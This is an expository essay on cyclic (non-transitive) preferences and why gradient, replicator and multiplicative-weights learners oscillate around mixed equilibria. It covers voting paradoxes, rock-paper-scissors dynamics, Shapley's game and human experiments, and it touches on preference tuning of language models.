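# Cyclic preferences and oscillation in learning, and whether acyclic or monotone constraints reduce it

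## Circular preferences and the learners that face them

Preferences are cyclic, or non-transitive, when they contain a loop, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. The standard example comes from voting. In 1785 Nicolas de Condorcet pointed out that a group can have cyclic preferences even when none of its members does. Suppose one voter ranks the options A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preference is cyclic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the same example with three equal blocks of a population instead of three voters.

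This makes it hard to give the group what it prefers, because two thirds of its members would rather have something else whichever option is chosen. The problem is worse for a program that learns by switching to whichever option beats its current one. Starting from A, the program moves to C, which beats A, then to B, which beats C, then back to A, which beats B. Each switch is an improvement on the option before it, so the program keeps cycling and never settles.

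Loops can arise without disagreement between people. For example, three dice can form one. Die A has the numbers 2, 4 and 9, die B has 1, 6 and 8, and die C has 3, 5 and 7, with each number on two faces. All three dice average 5. A beats B in five of the nine equally likely pairings, because its 2 and 4 each beat only the 1 and its 9 beats all three numbers. B beats C in five of nine, because its 6 beats two numbers and its 8 beats all three. C beats A in five of nine, because its 3 beats one number and its 5 and 7 beat two each.

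Chance can also produce a loop among options that have a true order. Suppose there are three such options, and the better one wins any single comparison 60% of the time. If each pair is compared once, the results will form a loop 24% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 in one direction, plus 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 in the other). The same calculation gives 26% for the dice, which do have a real loop. One comparison per pair is therefore almost no evidence of whether a cycle is real. Thousands of comparisons are enough to distinguish the two cases, because only the dice will still show a loop.

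### The preference matrix as a game

All of these comparisons fit in one table, the preference matrix P, whose entry P_ij is the probability that option i beats option j. Since one of the two must win, P_ij and P_ji add up to 1, and by convention an option meets itself at one half. For the dice the table looks like this:

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 5/9 | 4/9 |
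| B | 4/9 | 1/2 | 5/9 |
| C | 5/9 | 4/9 | 1/2 |

The margin of i over j is P_ij minus one half, so it is positive when i beats j more than half the time. Each die beats the next by a margin of 1/18. Condorcet's majorities have margins of 1/6, and in rock-paper-scissors, where rock always beats scissors, the margin is 1/2. A cycle is a chain of positive margins that returns to its starting option. Preferences without cycles are acyclic, and the options can then be ranked so that none has a positive margin over an option ranked above it.

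A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option head to head, though some definitions allow ties. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of repeated preference tuning, uses the stricter definition, in which the winner must beat each rival with probability above one half. Having a Condorcet winner is a weaker property than being acyclic. A fourth die with a 10 on every face would beat all the others, but A, B and C would still form a cycle.

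The table becomes a game when two players each pick an option without seeing the other's pick. The row player receives the margin of its option over the opponent's, so the payoff matrix is P with 1/2 subtracted from every entry. The opponent loses the same amount, which makes the game zero-sum. The game is also symmetric, because swapping the players' roles changes nothing. Players may also randomize. If the row player picks option i with probability π_i and the opponent picks option j with probability q_j, the row player's expected payoff is the sum of π_i (P_ij − 1/2) q_j over all pairs.

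A player facing an exact copy of itself wins half the time, whatever its probabilities are, as *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows.

A policy is the set of probabilities with which a player chooses its options, and a Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no player gains by changing only its own. Unlike a Condorcet winner, an equilibrium always exists here. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) studied learners that discover preferences only by comparing two options at a time. They write the preference matrix with entries from −1 to 1, each twice the margin, and use John von Neumann's minimax theorem to show that every such matrix, cyclic or not, has at least one policy that wins at least half the time against each option. They call this policy a von Neumann winner, and it is also known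 as a maximal lottery (*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning*, 2026). When a Condorcet winner exists, the von Neumann winner always chooses it.

In rock-paper-scissors there is no such option, and the answer is to mix equally. Let A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, all by the same margin m, and let a policy play them with probabilities a, b and c. Its expected payoffs are:

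- against A: m(c − b)
- against B: m(a − c)
- against C: m(b − a)

A policy that nobody can exploit needs all three to be at least zero. That requires c ≥ b, b ≥ a and a ≥ c, which is possible only if the probabilities are equal, so each must be one third. The size of the margin drops out: the dice, with their slight advantage of 1/18, have the same equilibrium as the playground game. (If the three margins differ, the mix tilts, and each option's share becomes proportional to the margin between the other two.)

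Against an opponent who plays each option with equal probability, every option has an expected payoff of zero. As long as the opponent doesn't change strategy, a player who drifts away from the equal mix loses nothing on average and has no incentive to return to it.

### How a learner moves

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, "policy" has the same meaning, except that the probabilities may depend on the situation. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) explains that a language model is also a policy, with the prompt as the situation and the response as the choice.

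Programs usually store one unrestricted number per option, called a logit, instead of the probabilities themselves. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by raising e to each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results for all options. This softmax policy gives every option a probability above zero.

A gradient step is a small change to the logits in the direction that raises expected payoff fastest. Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, gives the update for a single trial in which the learner tries an option that it chooses with probability p. The option's advantage is the amount by which its payoff exceeds the policy's average. If the advantage is positive, the option's logit rises by the step size times the advantage times (1 − p), and each other logit falls by the step size times the same advantage times that other option's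 probability. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) proves that, averaged over everything the learner might try, each logit moves in proportion to its option's probability times its advantage. The logit of a rarely chosen option therefore rises slowly, even when that option is the best available reply.

When such a learner plays the rock-paper-scissors game against a copy of itself, choosing A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each, C earns m/4, A earns nothing and B loses m/4. The next step therefore makes the learner play C more often and B less often. But as C becomes common, the best reply changes to B, and once B is common, it changes to A. Because the best reply changes with the learner's own mix, plain gradient steps circle the equal mix instead of reaching it.

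One common restraint is to subtract a penalty during training that grows as the policy moves away from an anchor, or reference policy. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum over options i of π_i times the logarithm of the ratio of π_i to the anchor's probability for i. With the equal mix as anchor, a 40/30/30 policy has a divergence of about 0.01 and an 80/10/10 policy about 0.46, so small departures add almost no penalty. For language models, the anchor is usually the model at the start of this stage of training.

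In the standard recipe that Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a language model learns from human comparisons only indirectly. A separate reward model first condenses them into a single score per response. This step often uses the Bradley–Terry model, which, as *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) points out, cannot represent circular preferences.

Everything so far concerns a single choice. In longer tasks each action leads to a new state, and the learner needs a value estimate: its current guess of the total future reward from a state or an action. Temporal-difference learning improves that guess after every step, without waiting for the task to end. With s for the current state, s′ for the next one and r for the reward in between, the update is

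V(s) ← V(s) + α × (r + γV(s′) − V(s)),

where α is the step size and γ discounts later rewards.

The chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* in Sutton and Barto's textbook illustrates the rule with a drive home, using minutes in place of rewards. A driver leaves the office expecting a 30-minute trip. Five minutes later, at the car, it is raining, and the driver now expects another 35 minutes, or 40 in total. With a step size of one half and no discounting, the estimate for "leaving the office" immediately rises from 30 to 35 minutes. But the 35 minutes remaining at the car were also an estimate. Updating each estimate partly from a neighboring one is called bootstrapping, and it spreads errors from one estimate to the others.

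### Three things that go by the name of instability

People use "unstable" to describe different problems with learning methods, and a fix for one may not help with another.

Oscillation may mean that the policy never settles, as in rock-paper-scissors. The natural measure is how much the policy varies over time, and Chen and colleagues use the variance of each option's probability over training. This is a little crude, since a policy that moves once from the equal mix to a clear winner and stays there also has some variance, even though it has not oscillated. It also matters which policy one examines, because the average of all the policies held during training (the time average) can be close to the equilibrium while the final policy (the last iterate) is elsewhere on the cycle.

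Oscillation can also mean that the value estimate swings. This can happen without an opponent or a loop, even if the policy stays fixed. Suppose the driver takes the same road every evening and updates the estimated travel time with a constant step size of one half. A slow truck on Monday pushes the estimate up, a clear road on Tuesday pulls it down, and the estimate keeps swinging for as long as the driver commutes. The swings come from noise in the outcomes and the size of the steps, and bootstrapping spreads them from state to state.

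The complaint may also be that training the same algorithm twice with different random seeds gives different results. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, built separate metrics for variability within a run and across runs. To measure variability within a run, they first subtract each score from the next, so that steady improvement doesn't count as instability. They applied the metrics to five algorithms on simulated control tasks and four on 60 Atari games, and found that the best performers were not always the most reliable.

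Those metrics are computed from performance scores, which can fail to show cycling at all. A learner that plays against a copy of itself wins half the time throughout training, so its score stays constant even while its policy cycles. Ten runs of that learner from the same starting point could follow nearly the same cycle and appear reproducible. Runs can also disagree without oscillating. In a game where two drivers only need to keep to the same side of the road, one run may settle on the left and another on the right. Evidence that a method narrows the spread between runs is therefore not evidence that it stops a policy from cycling, or vice versa.

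The two kinds of remedy are to remove the loops, so that the learner faces acyclic preferences, and to impose a monotone structure. "Monotone" has two unrelated meanings here. In game theory, a game is monotone if its combined gradient field, which is all the players' gradient steps taken together, never moves two points farther apart. In value estimation, a monotone constraint requires the estimates to respect an ordering known in advance. For example, if the road home from the office always passes the highway exit, the expected time home from the office cannot be shorter than from the exit, so the learner can reject any pair of estimates that violates this order.

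The question is whether removing cycles or imposing monotone structure reduces any of the three instabilities, and what is lost by doing so. The loss depends a good deal on where a cycle came from. If it came from too few comparisons, deleting it probably brings the data closer to the truth. If it is real, deleting it always does some harm. Any strict ranking of Condorcet's three options overrules a two-thirds majority on at least one pair, and the top-ranked option loses to another by two votes to one. A learner trained on that ranking may well settle down, but on an option that most voters like less than one of the others.

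## Why gradient learning circles in rock-paper-scissors

Suppose a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, and the learner plays against a copy of itself, choosing A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. On average, A scores b − c, B scores c − a and C scores a − b. The policy's average score is zero, so each option's advantage equals its own average score.

The easiest learner to analyze raises each option's logit at a rate equal to the option's advantage, in steps so small that the policy moves continuously. Its probabilities then follow the replicator equation, in which a′ stands for the rate of change of a:

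- a′ = a(b − c)
- b′ = b(c − a)
- c′ = c(a − b)

Biologists use the same equation for competing species, with a, b and c as shares of the population.

### A product that never changes

The relative growth rates of a, b and c are b − c, c − a and a − b respectively, which sum to zero. A product's relative growth rate is the sum of its factors' relative growth rates, so abc stays constant throughout learning.

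The product is largest at the equal mix, where it is 1/27. Each smaller positive value corresponds to a closed curve around the equal mix, and the learner stays on the curve where it started. It circles that curve forever, because the three rates of change can all be zero only at the equal mix or once an option has died out. For example, a learner that starts at 50% A, 25% B and 25% C has a product of 1/32, and each option's share swings between 19.1% and 50%.

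Mai, Mihail and colleagues (2018), in *Cycles in Zero-Sum Differential Games and Biological Diversity*, used the logarithm of this product to study species that beat one another in a circle. Even when they let the payoffs shift over time in favor of whichever species was rare, a similar quantity stayed constant, and the populations kept cycling without extinctions.

The softmax gradient learner from the previous section differs slightly because its logits move in proportion to probability times advantage. With tiny steps, it also follows closed curves, but the quantity that stays constant along them is (ab + bc + ca)³/(abc)². Near the equal mix, it moves at a third of the speed.

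To find the speed of the replicator learner, write a = 1/3 + x, b = 1/3 + y and c = 1/3 + z, where x, y and z are small and add up to zero. Dropping the products of small numbers leaves x′ = (y − z)/3, and likewise for the other two. Differentiating once more gives

x″ = (y′ − z′)/3 = (y + z − 2x)/9 = −x/3.

This is the equation of a weight on a frictionless spring. Its solution oscillates with period 2π√3, or about 10.9 time units. The linearized system has eigenvalues ±i/√3, whose real part is zero, so its oscillations stay the same size. A positive real part would make them grow, and a negative one would make them shrink.

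The size of the margins doesn't change the equilibrium, but it does set how fast the learner circles it. If the payoffs are the dice's margins of 1/18, the learner moves 18 times more slowly and a lap takes about 196 time units. A learner facing a weak cycle can therefore look settled for a long time because the training run is shorter than a lap.

### Why finite steps spiral outward

A real program uses a finite step size η. Near the equal mix, each step is at a right angle to the line from the equal mix to the current policy. At distance r from the equal mix, a step has length ηr/√3, so by Pythagoras's theorem the new distance is r√(1 + η²/3). This is larger than r, so each step moves the policy off its circle and farther from the equal mix.

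At η = 0.1, each step multiplies the distance by about 1.0017, so it doubles in about 417 steps, a little under four laps. At η = 0.01, doubling takes about 41,600 steps, or 38 laps. Smaller steps slow the drift but never reverse it.

The standard learner of this kind uses the multiplicative-weights update. It multiplies each option's probability by e raised to η times that option's payoff, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Equivalently, it adds η times each option's payoff to that option's logit. The table shows one such learner in self-play with η = 1, a step size chosen to be large so that the drift is easy to see.

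| Step | A | B | C | Product abc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0.0313 |
| 2 | 42.5% | 15.7% | 41.8% | 0.0279 |
| 4 | 21.1% | 18.2% | 60.7% | 0.0233 |
| 6 | 9.1% | 40.0% | 51.0% | 0.0184 |
| 8 | 8.9% | 70.9% | 20.2% | 0.0128 |
| 10 | 25.8% | 68.9% | 5.3% | 0.0094 |
| 12 | 66.3% | 31.0% | 2.7% | 0.0055 |
| 14 | 86.9% | 6.6% | 6.5% | 0.0038 |

After 14 steps the learner has completed one cycle. It is again playing mostly A, with B and C about equal, but A's share has risen from 50% to 87%.

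For any step size, the product of the three probabilities falls at every step unless the learner is already at the equal mix. The rescaling factor Z is the average of e^(η × payoff) over the learner's own choices. The three payoffs add up to zero, so the three exponentials multiply to 1, and the new product is the old one divided by Z³. Since e^u is at least 1 + u and the average payoff is zero, Z is at least 1. It equals 1 only if all three payoffs are zero, which happens only at the equal mix.

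Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved a much more general version of this. They measured the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy, which in rock-paper-scissors rises exactly when the product falls. In any two-player zero-sum game whose equilibrium uses every option, this divergence never decreases, and play moves toward the boundary, where some probabilities are zero. Their argument also covers players with different step sizes, step sizes that shrink over time, and several related learning rules.

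Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, independently reached the same conclusion for constant step sizes. For any threshold, however small, at least one option's probability is below it at every step after some point.

The oscillation gets more extreme with time, but the learner doesn't eventually give up on an option. Cheung showed that if a two-player zero-sum game has a single equilibrium, and that equilibrium uses every option, then for small enough steps at least two probabilities drop arbitrarily close to zero and recover above a fixed level infinitely often.

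Noise does not fix the circling. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) examines learners that see only the results of randomly sampled choices, as most reinforcement learners do. It shows that once play leaves a region around the equilibrium, the expected time until it returns is infinite.

### Why the average settles anyway

In the replicator equation, the logarithm of a changes at the rate b − c. Because a returns to its starting value after a full lap, b − c averages zero over the lap, so b and c have the same average. The same argument applied to b shows that c and a have the same average. All three averages are therefore exactly one third, whether the lap is narrow or wide.

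The table shows something similar, though less exactly. The average policy over steps 0 to 13 is 33% A, 38% B and 29% C, while the policy at step 14 is 87% A.

The general argument uses regret, the difference between what a learner earned and what the best single option would have earned against the same opponents. In self-play the learner earns zero, so its regret per round is what the best single option would earn against the time average of its policies. If regret per round shrinks to zero, no option beats that average, so the average is an equilibrium. The argument doesn't require any individual policy to be near the equilibrium.

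Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) point out in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* that regret can't be used to distinguish a learner that settles from one that cycles, because both can have equally low regret.

The usual guarantee for multiplicative weights holds when the step size is chosen to suit the length of the run or shrinks as the run goes on. Cheung notes that with a fixed step, the standard proof only limits regret per round to about the size of the step, which leaves open whether the average converges.

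In *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025) closed part of this gap for two other learners: fictitious play, in which each player chooses the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far, and gradient descent with a large constant step. They proved that in rock-paper-scissors and a family of larger games like it, total regret in self-play grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds (for gradient descent, from almost all starting points). After T rounds, the time average is therefore within about 1/√T of equilibrium, while the players' choices keep cycling. The proof relies on the regularity of these cycles to bound the regret.

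Averaging solves the problem for anyone who can store and play the average policy, but it doesn't help anyone who deploys the last iterate.

### The part of a game that rotates

The circling in rock-paper-scissors is a special case of what happens when several learners follow different objectives. In *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018) take the gradient of each player's loss with respect to that player's own parameters and join these gradients into one vector. They then study the matrix of the vector's derivatives, which describes how each part of the vector responds to each parameter. They call this matrix the game's Hessian, while a later version, *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (2019), uses the more common name, Jacobian.

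When there is only one loss, this matrix is symmetric because the order of the two derivatives doesn't matter. With several losses, it may not be symmetric. Any square matrix J is the sum of a symmetric part, (J + Jᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric part, (J − Jᵀ)/2, where Jᵀ is J with rows and columns swapped. An antisymmetric matrix turns every vector into one at a right angle to it, or into zero. Near an equilibrium, the antisymmetric part can therefore push the players only at right angles to their displacement from it, so whether they get closer or farther away depends only on the symmetric part.

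The smallest example has two players who each control one number. The first chooses x to minimize xy, and the second chooses y to minimize −xy. Gradient descent gives x′ = −y and y′ = x, so (x, y) circles around (0, 0). The Jacobian of the gradients (y, −x) has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), so its symmetric part is zero.

In rock-paper-scissors, the matrix that governs small movements around the equal mix is one third of the payoff table. That table is antisymmetric because whatever one option wins, the other loses. The matrix therefore has no symmetric part to pull learning back toward the equal mix.

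Balduzzi and colleagues call a game a potential game if its antisymmetric part is zero everywhere. All the players are then in effect descending a single function, and gradient descent converges. If the symmetric part is zero everywhere, they call the game Hamiltonian, after the equations of classical mechanics. The players then preserve half the squared length of the gradient vector, which plays the role of energy. In the two-number example this is (x² + y²)/2, so the players stay on the circle.

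Zero-sum games and Hamiltonian games overlap but are not the same. Suppose one player chooses x to reduce x² + y² and the other chooses y to increase it. The game is zero-sum, but neither player's gradient depends on the other's choice, so the learning dynamics do not rotate.

Most games have both parts. Rotation can then slow learning even where gradient descent converges, because it may force the learning rate to be extremely small. The matrix splits into the two parts at each point, but *On the Decomposition of Differential Game* (2024) explains that a game's gradient field generally can't be written as the sum of a potential game's and a Hamiltonian game's.

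### Recurrence

Closed orbits are easy to prove with three options and self-play. Mertikopoulos and colleagues asked how much of this result holds for two separate players with any number of options. They studied a family of learners called "follow the regularized leader". Each learner keeps a running total of what every option would have earned, and plays the mix that maximizes this total minus a penalty for playing too few options. One choice of penalty gives the replicator equation, and another gives a form of gradient ascent.

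They proved that if a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium that uses every option, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, a property called Poincaré recurrence. This holds even if the two players use different penalties.

The proof relies mainly on two facts. First, a conserved quantity, which generalizes the product abc, keeps the differences between the options' running totals within bounds. Second, a player's payoffs depend only on what the opponent does, so no total directly affects its own growth. As a result, a small cloud of starting points can stretch and bend as it moves, but its volume can't change. A cloud of fixed volume that moves forever in a limited space must eventually overlap with places it has already been, as Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 while studying the motion of three bodies under gravity. The fixed volume also rules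 out convergence, since a cloud that shrank to a point would lose its volume.

These learners apply the penalty to the running total, so it leaves the game unchanged. A penalty that changes the payoffs at every step, such as the pull toward an anchor, can stop the rotation, as a later section explains.

Players gradually stop choosing options that no equilibrium uses, and circle among the rest. They converge only if the game has exactly one equilibrium and each player chooses a single option in it. For example, when the all-10 die is added to the three circular dice, the learner ends up always choosing it. A loop in the preferences therefore keeps a learner circling only if the equilibrium is a mixture.

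### Chaos with two separate players

A learner playing against a copy of itself in rock-paper-scissors has only two free numbers, because the three probabilities add up to 1. The Poincaré–Bendixson theorem rules out chaos for continuous motion in two dimensions. Two players who start with different policies have four free numbers between them, so the theorem doesn't apply.

Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, simulated two replicator learners playing rock-paper-scissors. In their version, a tie gives one player a payoff of ε and the other −ε, so the game stays zero-sum. With ε = 0, the learners' paths were regular, though more complicated than a simple loop. With ε at 0.25 or 0.5, some paths were chaotic.

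The standard test for chaos is the largest Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which paths from two almost identical starts move apart. The researchers varied the initial probability that the first player chose its second option and left the rest of the start nearly unchanged. At ε = 0.25, the exponent was 0.049 when this probability was 1%, so the gap between neighboring paths doubled about every 14 time units. The exponent was 0.017 at 3% and indistinguishable from zero at 4%. Chaotic and regular paths lie so close together that one can't predict which kind a given start will produce.

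On average, players earn the same on every path as at the equilibrium, but their payoffs vary more from step to step. Sato and colleagues remark that a player who dislikes risk would prefer the equilibrium.

Chaos can also arise without uneven ties. *Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics and Chaos in Evolutionary Games on Networks* (2020) reports chaotic paths in simulations of the ordinary game when three players all compete with one another. But adding players doesn't always cause chaos. Czechowski and Piliouras (2023), in *Non-chaotic limit sets in multi-agent learning*, proved that a large family of learners avoids it in any connected game where each player has two options and at most one other player affects its payoffs.

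### When winning and losing are unequal

The closed orbits depend on a win being worth exactly as much as a loss costs. Let a win pay w and a loss cost l. The same calculation as before shows that the product abc now grows at the rate

(w − l) × (1 − 3(ab + bc + ca)).

The second factor is zero at the equal mix and positive everywhere else, so the sign of w − l decides what happens. If winning pays more than losing costs, the product rises and the learner spirals in to the equal mix. If losing costs more, the learner spirals out. The eigenvalues at the equal mix are −(w − l)/6 ± i(w + l)/(2√3), from which one can work out how much the distance changes in each lap:

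| A win pays | A loss costs | Path | Distance after one lap near the equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | spirals inward | 0.30 times as large |
| 1 | 1 | closed orbit | unchanged |
| 1 | 2 | spirals outward | 3.4 times as large |

In the first case, the inward pull can overcome the error from finite steps. With w = 2 and l = 1, a multiplicative-weights learner that starts near the equal mix converges to it if its step size is below 3/7.

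Preference tables don't have this safety margin, because they define a symmetric zero-sum game, in which the gain from a win exactly equals the loss from a defeat. Learning from preferences in self-play is therefore on the boundary between spiraling in and spiraling out, so even the small error from finite steps is enough to decide which happens.

Step size affects some other learners differently. Bednarik and Hofbauer (2017), in *Discretized Best-Response Dynamics for the Rock-Paper-Scissors Game*, studied a population in which a small fraction of players switches to the current best reply at each step. If the switching is continuous, the population converges to the equal mix even when w = l. With discrete steps of any size, the equal mix repels the population, which ends up circling in a band around it. The width of this band shrinks with the square root of the step size. At a step size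 of 0.01, the population stays within roughly five percentage points of the equal mix. The oscillation never stops, but small enough steps can make it arbitrarily small.

### Shapley's game and stable cycles

Averaging works in zero-sum games, but in 1964 Lloyd Shapley published a game in which it fails. In a common version, two players each choose A, B or C. The first player earns 1 for matching the second, and the second earns 1 for choosing the letter after the first player's, with A following C. All other payoffs are zero. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each letter with probability 1/3.

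Suppose that both play A. The second player does better by moving to B, and then the first player does better by following. The best replies go through six combinations, with the first player's choice given first:

AA → AB → BB → BC → CC → CA → AA

Under fictitious play, the two players follow this cycle forever, spending longer at each step. A player switches only when the opponent's recent moves outweigh all the earlier ones, and the record of earlier moves keeps growing. For the payoffs above, each step eventually lasts about 1.47 times as long as the one before, which makes each lap about ten times as long as the last. The most recent lap always accounts for most of the history, so the time average also cycles and never settles.

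Cycling can give the players a higher total payoff than the equilibrium does. In each round of the cycle, one player earns 1 and the other earns 0, for a total of 1 instead of 2/3.

A small push moves a replicator learner in rock-paper-scissors to a neighboring orbit, where it stays, but players pushed off the cycle in Shapley's game return to it. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, worked out which cycles are stable in this sense, for any finite number of players and options.

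They start from a graph of all the combinations of choices, with an arrow wherever one player would gain by switching. Continuous-time fictitious play moves along these arrows. For each arrow, they write down a matrix that converts the players' accumulated payoffs at one switch into those at the next. Multiplying the matrices around a cycle gives the effect of one full lap. The cycle is stable if the product's largest eigenvalue is real, greater than 1 and larger in absolute value than all the others, and if its eigenvector describes a path that follows the cycle and spends a positive amount of time at every step. In the version of Shapley's game above, this eigenvalue is about ten, so each lap lasts about ten times as long as the previous one. A computer can check these conditions in polynomial time.

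Biggar and Papadimitriou also proved that the replicator equation has exactly the same stable cycles as fictitious play, although its paths are smooth and those of fictitious play are straight lines with sudden turns. The test is unnecessary if no arrow leads out of a cycle, because the cycle then attracts all nearby play under the replicator equation, whatever the exact payoffs. Shapley's six steps form such a cycle.

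Cycles of four steps, the shortest possible, are an exception. They arise when two players each have two relevant options, as in matching pennies, where one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. The largest eigenvalue is then exactly 1. Laps don't get longer, a disturbed player moves to a neighboring orbit, and the time average converges to an equilibrium.

A game built from a preference table is zero-sum, so it can't contain a stable cycle like Shapley's, in which each lap takes longer than the last. Such a cycle would keep the time average of play from converging, and Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that this average converges under fictitious play in every two-player zero-sum game. Her result doesn't apply when each learner has its own objective and one's gain is no longer the other's loss, so even the average may keep circling.

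## Cycling observed in people, simulated learners and game-playing systems

The equations predict that certain learners will cycle. Testing this requires a record of how a policy changed over time, but many studies only count the loops in a payoff table. Those loops do not prove that a learner cycled, because loops can occur without any policy oscillating, as in the circular dice with the all-10 die added or the verdicts of a language model acting as a judge.

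### People playing rock-paper-scissors

The clearest evidence that people cycle comes from *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2013). The experiment had 11 sessions, each with a group of eight students. Each student chose a mix of rock, paper and scissors and earned points by playing it against the group's average mix. A colored map on the screen showed what every possible mix would earn against the group, so students didn't have to work out a best reply.

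The two main payoff tables have the same equilibrium (25% rock, 25% paper and 50% scissors), but theory predicts different learning in each:

| Payoffs | A tie pays | A win pays | A loss pays | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 36 | 66 or 96 | 24 or 30 | spirals in to the equilibrium |
| Unstable | 60 | 66 or 72 | 0 or 30 | approaches a fixed triangular loop |

As in the previous section, the stable table is the one where a win raises the payoff above that of a tie by more than a loss lowers it, and in the unstable table a win raises it by less. A third table reversed the unstable game, so the group should circle in the opposite direction. None of the three games is zero-sum, so the experiment tests the theory on both sides of the border between stable and unstable games, but not on the border itself, where preference tables lie.

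Each period lasted three minutes. In the "slow" treatment, a student's mix moved gradually toward the one they had clicked, taking ten seconds to go from one pure option to another. In the "instant" treatment, it jumped there immediately. In two "discrete" treatments, each period was divided into 20 rounds and all students changed at the same moment. Students could choose mixes in one of these treatments and only single options in the other.

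To count laps, the researchers plotted the group's average mix as a point in a triangle and drew a line from the equilibrium to the edge. They counted how often the point crossed the line in each direction. Their rotation index is the counterclockwise crossings minus the clockwise ones, divided by the total, so it is 1 or −1 for perfectly regular cycling and near 0 for none. Wang, Zhu and Xu (2013), in *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"*, found two errors in the counting program. Their corrected averages per period are:

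| Payoffs | Treatment | Counterclockwise | Clockwise | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | slow | 9.4 | 0.8 | 0.87 |
| Stable | instant | 25.2 | 5.5 | 0.65 |
| Stable | discrete, mixes | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.38 (not significant) |
| Stable | discrete, single options | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.13 (not significant) |
| Unstable | slow | 8.2 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| Unstable | instant | 31.9 | 0.9 | 0.94 |
| Unstable | discrete, mixes | 2.3 | 0.2 | 0.79 |
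| Unstable | discrete, single options | 1.9 | 0.3 | 0.79 |
| Unstable, reversed | slow | 0.3 | 8.5 | −0.93 |

The directions match the theory, including the reversal in the last row, and so do the relative sizes. Cason and colleagues measured a cycle's amplitude as the average squared distance from the equilibrium. It was larger with the unstable payoffs in all four treatments, but always below 0.187, the value for the predicted triangle. In theory, laps near the equilibrium should also take equally long in the stable and unstable games, because the games' eigenvalues there have the same imaginary part. The researchers found no significant difference in frequency.

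Contrary to prediction, the cycles did not die out with the stable payoffs. They usually shrank from period to period, but then leveled off with the group still about 0.1 away from the equilibrium. Cason and colleagues suggest that this is because people adjust in jumps and make mistakes. In their simulations of such players, even the stable game never settles if the jumps are too big (at one level of noise, more than 30% of the way to the best reply per step). This resembles the band around the equilibrium that Bednarik and Hofbauer derived for discrete steps. The explanation also fits the finding that treatments with larger effective steps had larger cycles, but the researchers developed it after collecting the data.

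It is less clear whether people cycle in the discrete version of the stable game. Wang and colleagues agree that they found no significant cycling around the equilibrium, but they searched for other center points and found two, one per treatment, around which the index was significant. This is weak evidence, because searching over many centers makes a significant result more likely by chance. One center has 40% paper, although students in that treatment played paper only 32% of the time on average, and the index around it was only 0.14.

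Evidence on whether people cycle in the zero-sum game is mixed. Cason and colleagues describe an experiment by Hoffman, Suetens and others in which groups of eight played 100 rounds of three versions of rock-paper-scissors, one of them zero-sum. Hoffman's team reported no cycles, and play in the zero-sum version was about as far from equilibrium as random choice would produce. However, the players moved in separate rounds, the condition in which Cason's groups cycled least. Engle-Warnick and Hopkins had the same two people play each other repeatedly and found some cycling in a zero-sum game.

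As in Shapley's game, the time average in the unstable games need not equal the equilibrium. A group following the predicted triangle would average 24% rock, 31% paper and 45% scissors. The groups in the instant treatment averaged 25%, 32% and 44%, much closer to the triangle's average than to the equilibrium's 25%, 25% and 50%. Students also earned slightly more by cycling than they would have at the equilibrium, averaging between 48.8 and 50.7 points in the unstable games, against 48 at the equilibrium.

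### Random games and six learning rules

Cason and colleagues chose games with a loop. In *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017) asked how common such games are and whether the loops predict which learners fail to settle.

The researchers began with a very simple learning rule in which two players take turns, and each switches to the best reply to the other's last choice. Play ends up either at a resting point, where both choices are best replies to each other, or in a cycle. For each game, the researchers divided the number of a player's options that belong to cycles by the number that belong to cycles or resting points. A game with one resting point and one cycle that uses two options per player therefore scores 2/3.

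They then generated 1,000 games with random payoffs and 20 options per player, and ran six more realistic learning rules on each game from 100 starting points:

- reinforcement learning, which repeats choices that paid well
- fictitious play
- a discrete-time version of the replicator equation
- experience-weighted attraction, a more general rule that fits data from human experiments well
- a noisy version of that rule, which sees only one sampled move at a time
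- a forward-looking version, in which each player tries to anticipate the other's next move

The share of best-reply cycles predicted failure to converge with an R² above 0.75 for every rule, but this figure is for averages over games with the same set of cycles and resting points. The outcome of a particular game may be harder to predict. Some runs failed to settle in games without cycles, and others settled on a mixed equilibrium in games that had only cycles.

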